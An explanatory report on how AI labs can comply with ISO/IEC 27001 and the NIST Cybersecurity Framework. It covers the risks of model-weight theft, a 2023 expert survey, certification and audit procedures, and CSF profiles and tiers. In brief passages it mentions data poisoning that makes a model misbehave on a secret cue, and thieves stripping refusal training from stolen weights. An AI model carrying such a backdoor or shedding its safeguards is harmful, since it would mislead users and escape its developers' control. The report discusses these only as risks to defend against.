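# Compliance of AI labs with ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

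## What are these two standards, and why are AI labs asked to follow them?

ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) are general guides to information security, which means protecting information and the systems that hold it from theft, tampering and loss. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard that sets requirements for how an organisation manages its security, and an independent auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The CSF, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, lists the results that a sound security programme should achieve. It has no official certification. Organisations of every kind, from manufacturers to local governments, use the two documents. In a 2023 survey on AI safety, most of the experts who responded agreed that the laboratories building the most capable AI models should also comply with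 standards like these.

### What an AI lab has to protect

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers called model weights. A large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training happens on a training cluster, which consists of thousands of specialised chips, storage, and the fast networks that link them.

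Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). That spending produces the model's weights, and a thief who copies them avoids the expense. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, notes that the model is many developers' entire product and that a competitor with a stolen copy could serve it to customers or train it further at negligible cost.

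Theft of model weights raises safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but these restrictions are often built into the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* warns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that gives a developer reason to be careful. Its list of likely attackers ranges from amateur hackers to nation states. The report identifies no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. Thefts could still have gone undisclosed, because a lab might not notice that a file had been copied, and would have reasons to keep quiet if it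 did.

Once a model is on sale, its developer needs copies of the weights wherever the model answers users' requests, so securing the training cluster protects only some of them. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control, while serving spreads the model over rented chips and shared data centres in many places, where the same weights may stay unchanged through millions of requests.

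Besides the weights, a lab has training code, the software that prepares the data and runs the training. It also has research secrets, such as unpublished methods and the results of failed experiments. These are harder to protect than weights because an employee can leave with an idea without copying anything, and a rival who learns it can train a better model. Finally, like any online business, a lab has customer data, including the questions people type, the documents they upload, and their account and payment details. Business customers tend to ask about this data before they sign a contract, while people who worry about the misuse of powerful AI ask about the weights. A lab can therefore satisfy its customers without having shown anyone how it protects the weights.

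### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort risks by whether they threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's glossary defines information security as preventing people from seeing, using, altering, disrupting or destroying information without permission, in order to preserve all three.

Confidentiality means that only the right people can access the information. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, gives the example of a breach in which criminals obtain clients' login details and sell them. At an AI lab, the most serious breach is the theft of model weights.

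Integrity means that information stays correct and complete. ISO gives the example of a staff member accidentally deleting a row in a file. A lab could accidentally damage its training data in a similar way. It also has to consider sabotage, such as an intruder slipping examples into the training data that make the finished model misbehave on a secret cue.

Availability means that people can reach the information when they need it. A company loses availability when its database goes offline and its backups are inadequate. At an AI lab, an outage might stop a training run halfway and leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

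Confidentiality, integrity and availability can conflict. For example, backups improve availability, but each backup of a model's weights is another copy that could be stolen. The two standards cover all three aims and let each organisation decide how much effort to put into each, based on its own risks. The argument for applying them to AI labs rests mostly on the need to keep model weights confidential.

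### A standard with certificates and a framework without

ISO publishes ISO/IEC 27001 jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The first edition appeared in 2005 and the current one in October 2022. The standard sets requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), which comprises the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation manages its security. IEC (2022) describes the requirements as applicable to organisations of any type, size or nature, and no organisation may claim conformity while leaving out any requirement in the standard's main clauses. Conformity means, in ISO's words, that the organisation "has put in place a system to manage risks" to the data it owns or handles. Such a system includes controls, which are single safeguards such as encryption, staff screening or limits on access, but the organisation picks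 them to suit its own assessment of its risks. Certification is voluntary. Some organisations adopt the practices without seeking it, while others hire an independent certification body to audit them, often, as ISO explains on its help pages, to reassure customers, partners and regulators. Tens of thousands of organisations hold a certificate.

NIST issued the first version of the CSF in 2014, after a presidential executive order, for organisations that run critical infrastructure. The National Law Review's *NIST Releases Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* gives hospitals and power plants as examples. Schools and local governments also adopted it, and in February 2024 NIST released version 2.0 for organisations in general, dropping "critical infrastructure" from the title. The CSF is a structured list of outcomes, not a checklist of actions (NIST, 2024). An organisation uses it to describe the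 security it has and the security it wants, then chooses how to work on the gap. NIST intends the outcomes to apply to every kind of technology, including AI systems. Most organisations use the CSF voluntarily. US federal agencies are the main exception, because a 2017 executive order made it mandatory for them. NIST notes that some companies also require it of their customers or suppliers.

The two standards differ in who checks whether a lab complies. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate names the body that issued it and its scope, meaning the parts of the organisation or the products that the auditors examined. NIST does not certify or endorse anyone's use of the CSF, has no plans for a programme to assess conformity, and leaves each organisation to decide how to measure whether the framework is working. A lab may benefit from paying a consultant to compare its security with the CSF, but there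 is no official pass mark for the consultant to apply. When a lab announces that it follows the CSF, outsiders therefore mostly have to take its word for it. This does not make the CSF a worse guide to running a security programme. An organisation can also use both standards, and NIST's online material links the CSF's outcomes to existing international standards.

Three other labels often appear beside these two on the security pages of AI companies, and readers easily mix them up:

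- SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard for managing the development and use of AI responsibly; organisations can obtain certificates for it, but its subject is the management of AI and not security.
- FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing and authorising the cloud services that federal agencies use.

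A lab may hold all three and still have no ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

### The 2023 survey

The demand that AI labs in particular comply with these standards goes back to a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) set out to find which safety practices already had broad support among experts. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "AGI labs" as organisations with the stated goal of building it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also included Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research.

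The researchers invited 92 experts from labs, universities, think tanks and elsewhere, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do on a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or chose "I don't know". Twenty statements were optional. The median respondent took 11 minutes to finish, so these are quick judgements.

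According to Statement 21, AGI labs "should comply with information security standards", such as ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and these standards "need to be tailored to an AGI context". Of the 51 respondents, 40 (78.4%) agreed, 31 strongly and 9 somewhat. Three strongly disagreed, one neither agreed nor disagreed, and 7 (13.7%) answered "I don't know".

How strong this support looks depends on whether the seven "I don't know" answers are counted. The agreement percentage includes them and is below the 85.2% average across all 50 statements. The mean score leaves them out and, at 1.48, is above the overall mean of 1.39. Among the 44 people who gave an opinion, 40 agreed, or about 91%.

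Schuett and colleagues suspected that they had caused the uncertainty by naming examples that were too specific. This is plausible, because the statement on enterprise risk management also named two frameworks and had the survey's highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 25.5%. The researchers had chosen people for their knowledge of areas relevant to AGI safety and governance, and someone can know a great deal about those areas without having come across ISO standards. Some of the seven may have favoured security standards in general but had no view on these two.

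Three respondents strongly disagreed, more than on any other statement. None of them can have been academics or members of civil society (think tanks and nonprofit organisations), because those groups were so small, and their mean scores so high (1.89 and 1.70), that a single "strongly disagree" would not fit the figures. The three must have worked at labs or in the remaining sectors, such as government and consulting. Lab employees were the most supportive group over the survey as a whole, but on this statement their mean score was the lowest of the three groups, at 1.27. That gap is weak evidence, because the sample included only 25 lab employees and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single statement. The researchers did not ask for reasons, but lab employees may have been thinking of the cost of complying, or may have doubted that the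 standards fit their work.

It did ask about security in several other ways, and the answers put statement 21 in proportion. These are the results for seven security practices:

| Labs should... | People answering | Agreed | "I don't know" | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have a plan for responding to security incidents | 39 | 97.4% | 0% | 1.74 |
| take adequate measures against espionage | 38 | 97.4% | 0% | 1.63 |
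| share security information with each other | 38 | 92.1% | 2.6% | 1.49 |
| comply with information security standards | 51 | 78.4% | 13.7% | 1.48 |
| require two people for critical decisions | 38 | 84.2% | 7.9% | 1.43 |
| build up to "military-grade" security | 51 | 88.2% | 2.0% | 1.40 |
| track all copies of powerful models' weights | 39 | 76.9% | 7.7% | 1.31 |

The survey had separate statements on protection against espionage and "military-grade" security. A respondent who thought ISO/IEC 27001 was a modest first step could therefore agree with statement 21 and also call for much stronger measures. Most of the sample supported all of these practices. The survey is evidence that experts wanted labs to comply with recognised standards, but not that they thought compliance would be enough.

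The call for tailoring is harder to interpret. Organisations are already meant to fit each document to their own risks, so the respondents may have been endorsing something that any careful user would do anyway, or they may have wanted a special version for AI. Schuett and colleagues did not say what tailoring would involve or when labs should comply. Both gaps carry over to the forecasting question based on the statement, about what share of leading labs will comply by 2030. The statement on military-grade security was much more definite about the goal, which was for a lab's security to grow with the capabilities of its models until it matches or exceeds that of intelligence agencies. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor the CSF prescribes that level of protection for anyone.

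## What does ISO/IEC 27001 require, and how does a lab get certified?

The requirements of ISO/IEC 27001 take up only about ten pages. Most of them set out a process for managing security, in which an organisation must determine what it is protecting, assess the risks, choose controls and check whether they work. The standard does not set a minimum strength for encryption or name the attackers that an organisation must stop, so two labs with very different levels of protection can both conform to it.

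Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 27001 contain its requirements. The first three clauses cover its purpose, references and definitions, and Annex A lists 93 reference controls.

### Clauses 4 to 10

Under clause 4, an organisation works out which internal and external issues affect its information security. An amendment of February 2024 requires it to consider whether climate change is one of them. The organisation also identifies interested parties, such as customers, regulators and business partners, and decides which of their requirements the ISMS will address. The main product of this clause is a written scope for the ISMS. In setting the scope, the organisation has to consider where its work depends on other organisations. For instance, a lab that rents chips from a cloud company needs to know whether it or the cloud company is responsible for securing them.

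Clause 5 gives top executives duties that they cannot simply leave to the security team. They must establish a written security policy, supply the resources and make sure the ISMS is part of the organisation's ordinary processes. They must also assign someone to report to them on how well the ISMS performs.

Clause 6, on planning, contains the core of the standard. In the text that IEC publishes, the organisation has to:

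1. set criteria for assessing risks and for deciding which risks are acceptable;
2. identify the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in scope, and an owner for each risk;
3. estimate the consequences and the realistic likelihood of each risk, and from these its level;
4. compare those levels with the criteria and decide which risks to treat first;
5. choose how to treat them, for example by adding controls, giving up a risky activity or sharing the risk with another party;
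6. determine the controls this requires, compare them with Annex A and write a Statement of Applicability;
7. write a risk treatment plan, and get the risk owners to approve it and to accept whatever risk remains.

An organisation can choose how to score its risks, for example by rating them high, medium or low or by estimating losses in money, provided that repeated assessments give consistent and comparable results. Clause 6 also requires security objectives, which should be measurable where practicable. For each objective, the organisation plans what it will do, what resources it needs, who is responsible, when the work will finish and how it will judge the result.

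Clause 7 covers people and documents. The organisation must keep evidence that anyone whose work affects security is competent to do it. Everyone working under its control must know the security policy and the implications of breaking the rules. The organisation must also control its documents so that people can find the current version and outsiders cannot tamper with them.

Clause 8 requires the organisation to put its plans into practice. It must carry out the risk treatment plan and repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever it proposes or undergoes a significant change, which would presumably include moving a training run to a new data centre. The organisation must also control any outside products and services that are relevant to the ISMS.

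Clause 9 requires the organisation to decide what to measure about its ISMS and evaluate the results. It must also conduct internal audits, using auditors who can be objective, to test whether the ISMS meets the standard and the organisation's own rules. Top management must review the ISMS, considering the audit results, the state of the risk treatment plan, feedback from interested parties and any unfinished actions from the last review.

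Finally, clause 10 covers what the organisation must do when it finds a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. For example, if an internal auditor finds that a former employee still has a working login, the organisation has to close the account, work out why it stayed open, and check for others like it. It then has to remove the cause if necessary, check later that the remedy worked, and keep a record of the whole process.

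ISO/IEC 27001 requires risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews at "planned intervals", but lets the organisation decide how often. In practice, an organisation that wants to keep its certificate cannot let the audits and reviews lapse for long, because outside auditors ask about both on their regular visits.

### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

The 93 controls in Annex A fall into four themes:

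| Theme | Number of controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | rules on access, an inventory of information, security terms in supplier contracts |
| People | 8 | background checks, confidentiality agreements, rules for remote working |
| Physical | 14 | entry controls, monitoring of premises, handling of storage media |
| Technological | 34 | encryption, logging, backups, prevention of data leaks |

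The 2022 edition has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, mostly because it merges older ones. *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, a bulletin from Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, lists 11 new controls, 24 that combine older ones and 58 updated ones.

Each control is a sentence or two, and most leave room for judgement. The control on physical entry, for example, requires organisations to protect secure areas with "appropriate entry controls and access points". A badge reader may be appropriate for an ordinary office, while a building full of AI chips may need guards and searches. Background checks must also be proportional to the sensitivity of the information and the perceived risks. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives detailed guidance on each control, but organisations cannot get a certificate for following it.

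An organisation may take controls from any source or design them itself, and then compares its choices with Annex A. A certified organisation therefore hasn't necessarily implemented every control in Annex A, although people often describe the annex as a completed checklist. The International Accreditation Forum's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) describes the purpose of the comparison as confirming that the organisation has not "inadvertently omitted" a necessary control. If the comparison reveals a gap, the organisation has to update its risk treatment plan and implement the missing control.

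The Statement of Applicability lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether the organisation has implemented them, and the reasons for leaving out any Annex A controls. The organisation cannot leave out any of the requirements in clauses 4 to 10.

An outsider can learn more about how a lab protects its models from its Statement of Applicability than from its certificate. Two labs might hold certificates with identical wording even though one has chosen far more controls. The statement may show that a lab controls access to its weights, but not how hard those controls would be to defeat.

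### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Clause 6 lets the organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, with no upper limit. A lab might conclude that it could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service at a price it is willing to pay. It can then record the risk, adopt the controls it considers worthwhile and ask the risk owner to accept the remaining risk. If it follows the process properly, it can still conform to the standard.

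This arrangement makes sense because no single threshold would suit both a dental practice and a bank. Requiring a risk owner to approve the remaining risk also makes it harder for managers to claim later that they weren't told about it.

An AI lab's risk owner works for the lab, but much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people outside it. Clause 4 gives those people some standing as interested parties, but the lab decides which of their requirements are relevant and which ones the ISMS will address. Laws and contracts constrain the lab more firmly, because an Annex A control calls for it to identify its legal and contractual duties and document how it meets them.

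Outside auditors can test whether a lab's decisions are consistent. They consider how the lab's risk decisions relate to its treatment plan and Statement of Applicability, according to *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, an article from CQI, a British professional body for quality management. They could object if a lab rated a risk as intolerable and then did nothing about it, but they would have weaker grounds for objecting if the lab had openly decided to tolerate a serious risk.

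### From application to certificate

Outside certification bodies issue the certificates. ISO does not, and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. The certification bodies follow rules that ISO and IEC publish separately. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds requirements for bodies that certify an ISMS (ISO, 2024). The steps below follow IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), an American accreditation body's summary of the general rules.

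The lab begins by applying to a certification body. It states the scope it wants, describes its sites, staff and operations, and lists any outsourced processes that affect conformity. It also has to name any consultants who helped with the ISMS, so the certification body can check for threats to its own impartiality. If the certification body turns the application down, it explains why.

Stage 1 checks whether the lab is ready for stage 2. Auditors read the lab's documents, examine the proposed scope, and check whether the lab is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. They tell the lab about any areas of concern that could become nonconformities in stage 2, and the lab then has time to address them. If the problems are serious, the certification body may repeat all or part of stage 1.

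In stage 2, auditors visit the lab to check whether the ISMS works in practice. They interview staff, observe processes and review records. They write up each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence for it, and discuss it with the lab to make sure the evidence is accurate. They are not allowed to suggest a cause or a solution. The lab must work these out itself so that the auditors don't later assess their own advice.

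The audit team recommends whether to grant the certificate, but other people at the certification body make the decision. Before they decide, the lab must correct any major nonconformities and have a plan for correcting the minor ones. If the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before it can recommend certification.

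A certificate normally lasts three years. The first surveillance audit takes place within 12 months of the certification decision, and there must be at least one every calendar year except in a recertification year. Surveillance audits are narrower than the original audit, but each one covers internal audits, the management review, complaints, and progress on earlier nonconformities. Before the certificate expires, auditors conduct a recertification audit, and a new three-year cycle begins.

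Certification bodies can also visit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. They must suspend a certificate if the holder fails to meet the requirements or refuses the regular audits. A suspension rarely lasts more than six months. If the holder has not resolved the problem by then, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

### What the auditors do not see

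Auditors check only a sample. For example, they might check who approved 20 of several hundred access requests, and they would miss an improper approval among the rest. The rules require every audit report to include a disclaimer that the audit relied on sampling. The audit team also decides which of the lab's controls to examine and how closely.

The rules limit sampling between locations. Where a client does the same work at many sites, a certification body may visit only some of them and keep a written justification of its choice. Sampling is not appropriate where the sites do different work, so if a lab's head office and data centre are both in scope, auditors should not treat a visit to the head office as evidence about the data centre.

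Auditors assess whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal and contractual duties, but the audit is not a check of legal compliance. The general rules also do not require auditors to try to break into the client's systems as a skilled attacker would. They use interviews, observation and reviews of records, which work well for discovering that staff ignore a policy but less well for finding a software flaw that nobody at the lab knows about.

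### How long it takes and what it costs

First certification has no fixed timetable. A lab that already manages its security well may mainly need to document what it does and run its first internal audit and management review, while other labs have to build a security management system first.

Certification bodies set their own fees, which depend largely on how many days the auditors need. They calculate this from the number of people and factors such as the client's complexity, technology, outsourcing, risks and earlier audit results. For companies with several sites, the calculation now starts from the total number of people working for the company rather than the number of sites, according to *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* by the German security consultancy usd. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes that the revised method also takes account of people who perform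 certain identical activities. Because headcount matters, an AI lab with a few thousand employees and billions of dollars' worth of chips may need less audit time than a much larger company whose information is less valuable, although auditors can allow for the lab's complexity and risks.

In 2023 ISO sold the text of the standard for 124 Swiss francs. Staff time and any new controls that the risk assessment shows to be necessary are much larger expenses. For a lab that can afford to train a frontier model, the auditors' fees are unlikely to be the main obstacle. Requiring formal approvals and records for research systems could be a bigger one, because it would slow down the researchers.

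### The rule on scope

A certificate applies only within its stated scope, which can be one business unit, one location or the systems behind one product. It is not evidence either way about the rest of the organisation. If a lab's certificate covers the service customers use to access its models but not the cluster where it trains them, the auditors had no reason to look at the cluster.

The lab cannot choose its scope arbitrarily. Clause 4 requires it to consider the demands of interested parties and its dependence on other organisations, and the audit report must include a conclusion on whether the scope is appropriate. But a narrow scope is legitimate, and often sensible for a company that wants to reassure buyers of a particular product.

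Scope can also change after certification. A lab that wants to add its research systems applies for an extension, and the auditors may examine them during a surveillance visit. If part of an organisation fails to meet the requirements, the certification body may remove that part from the scope and leave the certificate in force for the rest. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs the current version. A lab can accurately be described as "ISO 27001 certified" whether it has certified a single product or everything it does.

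### Accreditation, and how to check a certificate

An organisation chooses its certification body and pays for the audit, which gives the certification body a commercial reason to be lenient. Accreditation is the main outside check on this. ISO defines it as formal recognition by an independent body that a certification body operates according to international standards. Most countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. Accreditation bodies regularly evaluate one another under an international arrangement that lets a certificate from one country count in another. The IAF ran that arrangement until the end of 2025, when a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over.

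ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves accreditation up to the certification body, but strongly recommends following ISO/IEC 17021-1 either way. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, gives the example of a certification body so well regarded in a specialised sector that it sees no benefit in paying for accreditation. An unaccredited certificate may therefore reflect a careful audit, but a customer can't easily tell, because no independent body has confirmed that the auditor is competent. The better-known labs could readily afford an accredited auditor, so a customer would have reason to ask why one of them had an unaccredited certificate.

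A copy of the certificate is a better starting point for checking a lab's claim than a badge on a website, which may omit the scope. The certificate should identify the certification body, the edition of the standard, the scope and the dates. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* recommends either searching IAF CertSearch, a global database, or contacting the certification body or accreditation body directly. CertSearch contains only accredited certificates, so a lab that does not appear there may still hold an unaccredited one. In that case, a reader can ask the certification body named on the certificate.

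Certificates to the previous edition, from 2013, are no longer valid. ISO published the current edition on 25 October 2022, and the IAF gave organisations three years to move to it. Accredited bodies had to stop issuing new certificates to the 2013 edition by 30 April 2024, and any remaining ones had to expire or be withdrawn by 31 October 2025. The same deadline applied to national versions with other dates in their titles. In Ireland, for example, NSAI withdrew certificates to a 2017 version.

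Organisations had three years to make the move, but the work required was fairly modest. The main changes were to Annex A, and the IAF expected that the effect on organisations "need not be significant". It set the minimum extra audit time at half a day for organisations that combined the move with recertification, and one day for others. A lab that still displays a certificate to the 2013 edition has probably either let its certification lapse or failed to update its website. Neither would be strong evidence about the quality of its security, but a buyer should ask which it is.

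### How many organisations hold one

ISO counts valid certificates in an annual survey. The total for 2024, the latest year available, was 96,709 certificates covering 179,877 sites, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025). A site is a permanent location where an organisation works or provides a service, and one certificate can cover several.

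ISO's survey for 2020 found 44,486 certificates, so the total more than doubled in four years. *The impact of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on digital trade*, an ISO-funded report by Wu, Liu and Niu, puts the figure for 2023 at 82,566, which would mean growth of about 17% in the following year. These comparisons are approximate, because ISO used to ask certification bodies for their figures and now draws on the records in CertSearch. Both methods rely on accredited bodies, so the true total, including unaccredited certificates, is higher.

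## What does the NIST Cybersecurity Framework ask for, and what would complying with it mean?

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) has no certificates, so there is no equivalent count of organisations that comply with it. The framework has three parts. The Core is a list of outcomes, Profiles let an organisation compare its security with that list, and Tiers are an optional scale for how rigorously it manages risk. Each organisation decides which outcomes to pursue and how far to take them, so two companies that say they comply with the CSF can mean quite different things.

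### Six functions and 106 outcomes

The Core divides security work into six functions. Each function contains categories, and each category contains subcategories, which are the individual outcomes.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | strategy, policy, roles, oversight, suppliers | 6 | 31 |
| Identify | what the organisation has and what threatens it | 3 | 21 |
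| Protect | access control, training, data security and other safeguards | 5 | 22 |
| Detect | monitoring and the analysis of suspicious events | 2 | 11 |
| Respond | containing, investigating and reporting incidents | 4 | 13 |
| Recover | restoring systems and keeping people informed | 2 | 8 |
| Total | | 22 | 106 |

Govern is the newest function, added in version 2.0, and the largest, with 31 outcomes. Many are about management, such as leaders being accountable for security risk, the organisation stating how much risk it will tolerate, and the security programme having adequate resources. Ten concern suppliers, including knowing which suppliers are most critical, putting security terms in contracts, and planning for what happens after a contract ends. These ten matter to an AI lab that relies on other companies' chips and data centres to train its models.

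The other functions are closer to what most people think of as cybersecurity. Under Identify, an organisation keeps inventories of its hardware, software and data, records their weaknesses, and checks that equipment is authentic before using it. Protect includes controlling who can access which systems and preventing unauthorised software from running. Detect covers monitoring networks, buildings, staff activity and outside service providers. Under Recover, an organisation checks its backups for tampering before restoring from them. For a lab, this could mean checking a saved copy of a half-trained model before resuming training.

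NIST intends organisations to work on all the functions at once rather than in sequence, with continuous monitoring and with response and recovery plans ready at any time. The number of outcomes in a function does not indicate its importance.

### From one outcome to the detailed controls

Each outcome has a code, such as PR.DS-01 for the first outcome in the data security category of Protect. Its full text is "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data-at-rest are protected". Data at rest is data in storage, such as a file of model weights on a disk. The outcome does not specify how strong the protection should be, or against whom.

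For more detail, an organisation can follow NIST's references from the outcome to other documents. The most important is NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls in 20 families. NIST publishes a mapping between the CSF and SP 800-53. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft guide to using the CSF for AI, reproduces it. The mapping links PR.DS-01 to 14 controls, on subjects such as backups, encryption keys, network boundaries and malicious code.

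The most direct match is SC-28, "Protection of Information at Rest". Its text, as given in STIGViewer's *Protection of Information at Rest*, has blanks where the organisation specifies which information it will protect and which properties of that information, such as confidentiality or integrity. An enhancement, SC-28(1), adds encryption or similar techniques to prevent people from reading or changing the information without permission. CSF Tools' *SC-28* lists this enhancement in NIST's moderate and high baselines, which are predefined sets of controls for systems where a breach would do serious or severe harm.

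PR.DS-01 is a broad aim and SC-28(1) is a recognisable safeguard for achieving it, but the organisation still makes the main decision, which is what information the safeguard covers. One lab could fill in the blank in SC-28(1) with "model weights" and another with "customer records", and both could say that they use SC-28 to achieve PR.DS-01.

The CSF does not require organizations to achieve its outcomes in a particular way. NIST says that a control from SP 800-53 may be one of many references needed to achieve an outcome. It also publishes examples of how to achieve each outcome, but these are not a baseline of required actions. A lab that has a better way to protect its stored data can use that instead.

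### Profiles and Tiers

A CSF Profile describes an organisation's security in terms of the Core. A Current Profile records the outcomes the organisation is achieving and to what extent, while a Target Profile records the ones it has chosen to aim for. NIST suggests a way of using them in five steps, which a lab might apply to its research network as follows:

1. The lab decides what the Profile will cover, in this case the research network and not the office computers.
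2. It gathers its policies, risk records, existing safeguards and any legal requirements.
3. For each outcome it has selected, it writes down what it does now and what it wants to do.
4. It compares the two, and turns the gaps into a plan with priorities.
5. It carries out the plan, updates the Profile and repeats the process as often as necessary.

An organisation can have as many Profiles as it likes, each with a different scope. It can show customers a Current Profile, or give suppliers a Target Profile to set out what it expects from them. Organisations with similar needs can share a Community Profile, a published set of priorities that each can use as a starting point for its own Target Profile.

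The four Tiers describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages its security risks:

- **Tier 1, Partial:** It deals with risks case by case and knows little about the risks from its suppliers.
- **Tier 2, Risk Informed:** Managers approve security practices, but these may not apply across the whole organisation.
- **Tier 3, Repeatable:** Formal policies apply throughout the organisation, and it reviews and updates them regularly.
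- **Tier 4, Adaptive:** It adjusts its practices as threats change, using past incidents and predictive signs, and executives consider security alongside financial risks.

The Tiers are optional. NIST encourages an organisation to move up a Tier when its risks are greater, when someone with authority over it requires more, or when the benefits justify the cost. A Tier is a poor guide to which attackers an organisation could keep out. For example, a small company might run a Tier 4 programme suited to ordinary criminals and still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

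### Why nobody can hold a CSF certificate

The way NIST wrote the CSF would make it difficult to certify organisations against it, even if NIST wanted to. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor looks for unmet requirements, but NIST explicitly does not prescribe the CSF's outcomes or how to achieve them. A lab that has not achieved an outcome has a gap to record in its Current Profile but has not broken a rule, and it may decide that the gap is not worth closing.

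A certificate would also need a pass mark, and a count of achieved outcomes would be a poor one. A lab that achieved every outcome except the 22 under Protect would score 84 out of 106, or 79%, with almost no access control or data security. Even a single outcome is hard to judge. Stored data can be "protected" by a password or by encryption with keys that no single employee can use, and the Core has no scale for distinguishing the two.

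Finally, certification needs rules for auditors, and NIST provides none comparable to those that ISO/IEC 27001 certification bodies follow. A consultant could still issue a client a "certificate", but it would show only that the client had met the consultant's own criteria.

This design is reasonable for a framework that both schools and power companies use, but it is a problem for outsiders who want to know whether an organisation complies.

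### What a claim of compliance could mean

A public statement that a company "follows" or "aligns with" the CSF is the weakest evidence, and also the evidence outsiders are most likely to see. It may mean only that the security team has arranged its policies under the six functions. A company could honestly make this statement while its Current Profile was full of gaps, since a Profile is meant to reveal them. The company can also benefit from making the statement because, according to Mondaq's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, customers, investors and regulators tend to view organisations that align with the framework as more secure.

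A self-assessment is better, at least if the company shares it. Employees know their own systems, and a written Profile commits them to specific answers that someone can later check. But they are assessing their own work, and NIST's definition of a Current Profile includes outcomes that the organisation is only "attempting to achieve", so a reader would need to know which ones those were.

Hiring an outside consultant removes part of this problem, but the client chooses the consultant, the scope and the depth of the work, so how useful the assessment is depends on the contract. Two reports with the same title could be based on very different work. One consultant might spend a week interviewing managers, while another might try to break into the research network, which would be a harder test than an ordinary ISO/IEC 27001 audit.

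An organisation comes closest to complying with the framework, in the ordinary sense, when it meets its Target Profile. Compliance then has a definite meaning, because the goal is written down and a claim to have met it can be false. However, the organisation writes its own Target Profile and can set an easy one. The claim would be much stronger, and close to certification, if the target came from outside, for example from a demanding Community Profile, and an independent assessor confirmed that the lab had met it.

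A buyer or regulator could learn a lot about a lab's claim by asking which version of the CSF it used, which systems the Profile covers, who did the assessment and when, and which outcomes the lab has not achieved. Labs have a legitimate reason not to publish the last answer, because a list of gaps would help attackers, but they could share it in confidence.

### How the CSF compares with ISO/IEC 27001

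ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework cover largely the same subjects. Both call for an organisation to understand what outsiders expect of it, assess its risks, assign responsibilities, monitor its suppliers and learn from its mistakes. They differ mainly in what is compulsory and who checks compliance.

| | CSF 2.0 | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 106 outcomes | requirements in clauses 4 to 10, and 93 reference controls |
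| What an organisation may leave out | any outcome | Annex A controls, with reasons, but no requirement in the clauses |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | the organisation | the organisation |
| Main documents | Current and Target Profiles | risk treatment plan and Statement of Applicability |
| Grading | four optional Tiers | the ISMS conforms or it does not |
| Official outside check | none | audits by a certification body, normally every year |
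| What an outsider can ask to see | a Profile or an assessment, if there is one | a certificate with a stated scope |
| Price of the text | free | 124 Swiss francs in 2023 |

An organisation that has done the work for either ISO/IEC 27001 or the CSF can reuse much of it for the other. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists mappings that NIST has published between the CSF and SP 800-53, and between SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001. A security team can therefore use SP 800-53 to trace an outcome in the CSF to a control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001.

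The matches are often loose. Open Security Architecture's *SC-28 Protection of Information at Rest*, an independent mapping, links SC-28 to PR.DS-01 in the CSF and to three controls in Annex A, which cover equipment away from the premises, users' devices and cryptography. None of the three covers quite the same subject as SC-28. A mapping can point a security team to relevant work it has already done, but the team still has to check whether that work is enough.

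For an outsider judging an AI lab, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is better evidence than a CSF assessment, provided the certificate covers the systems that matter. If it covers only a customer product, a detailed CSF assessment of the research network would be more informative.

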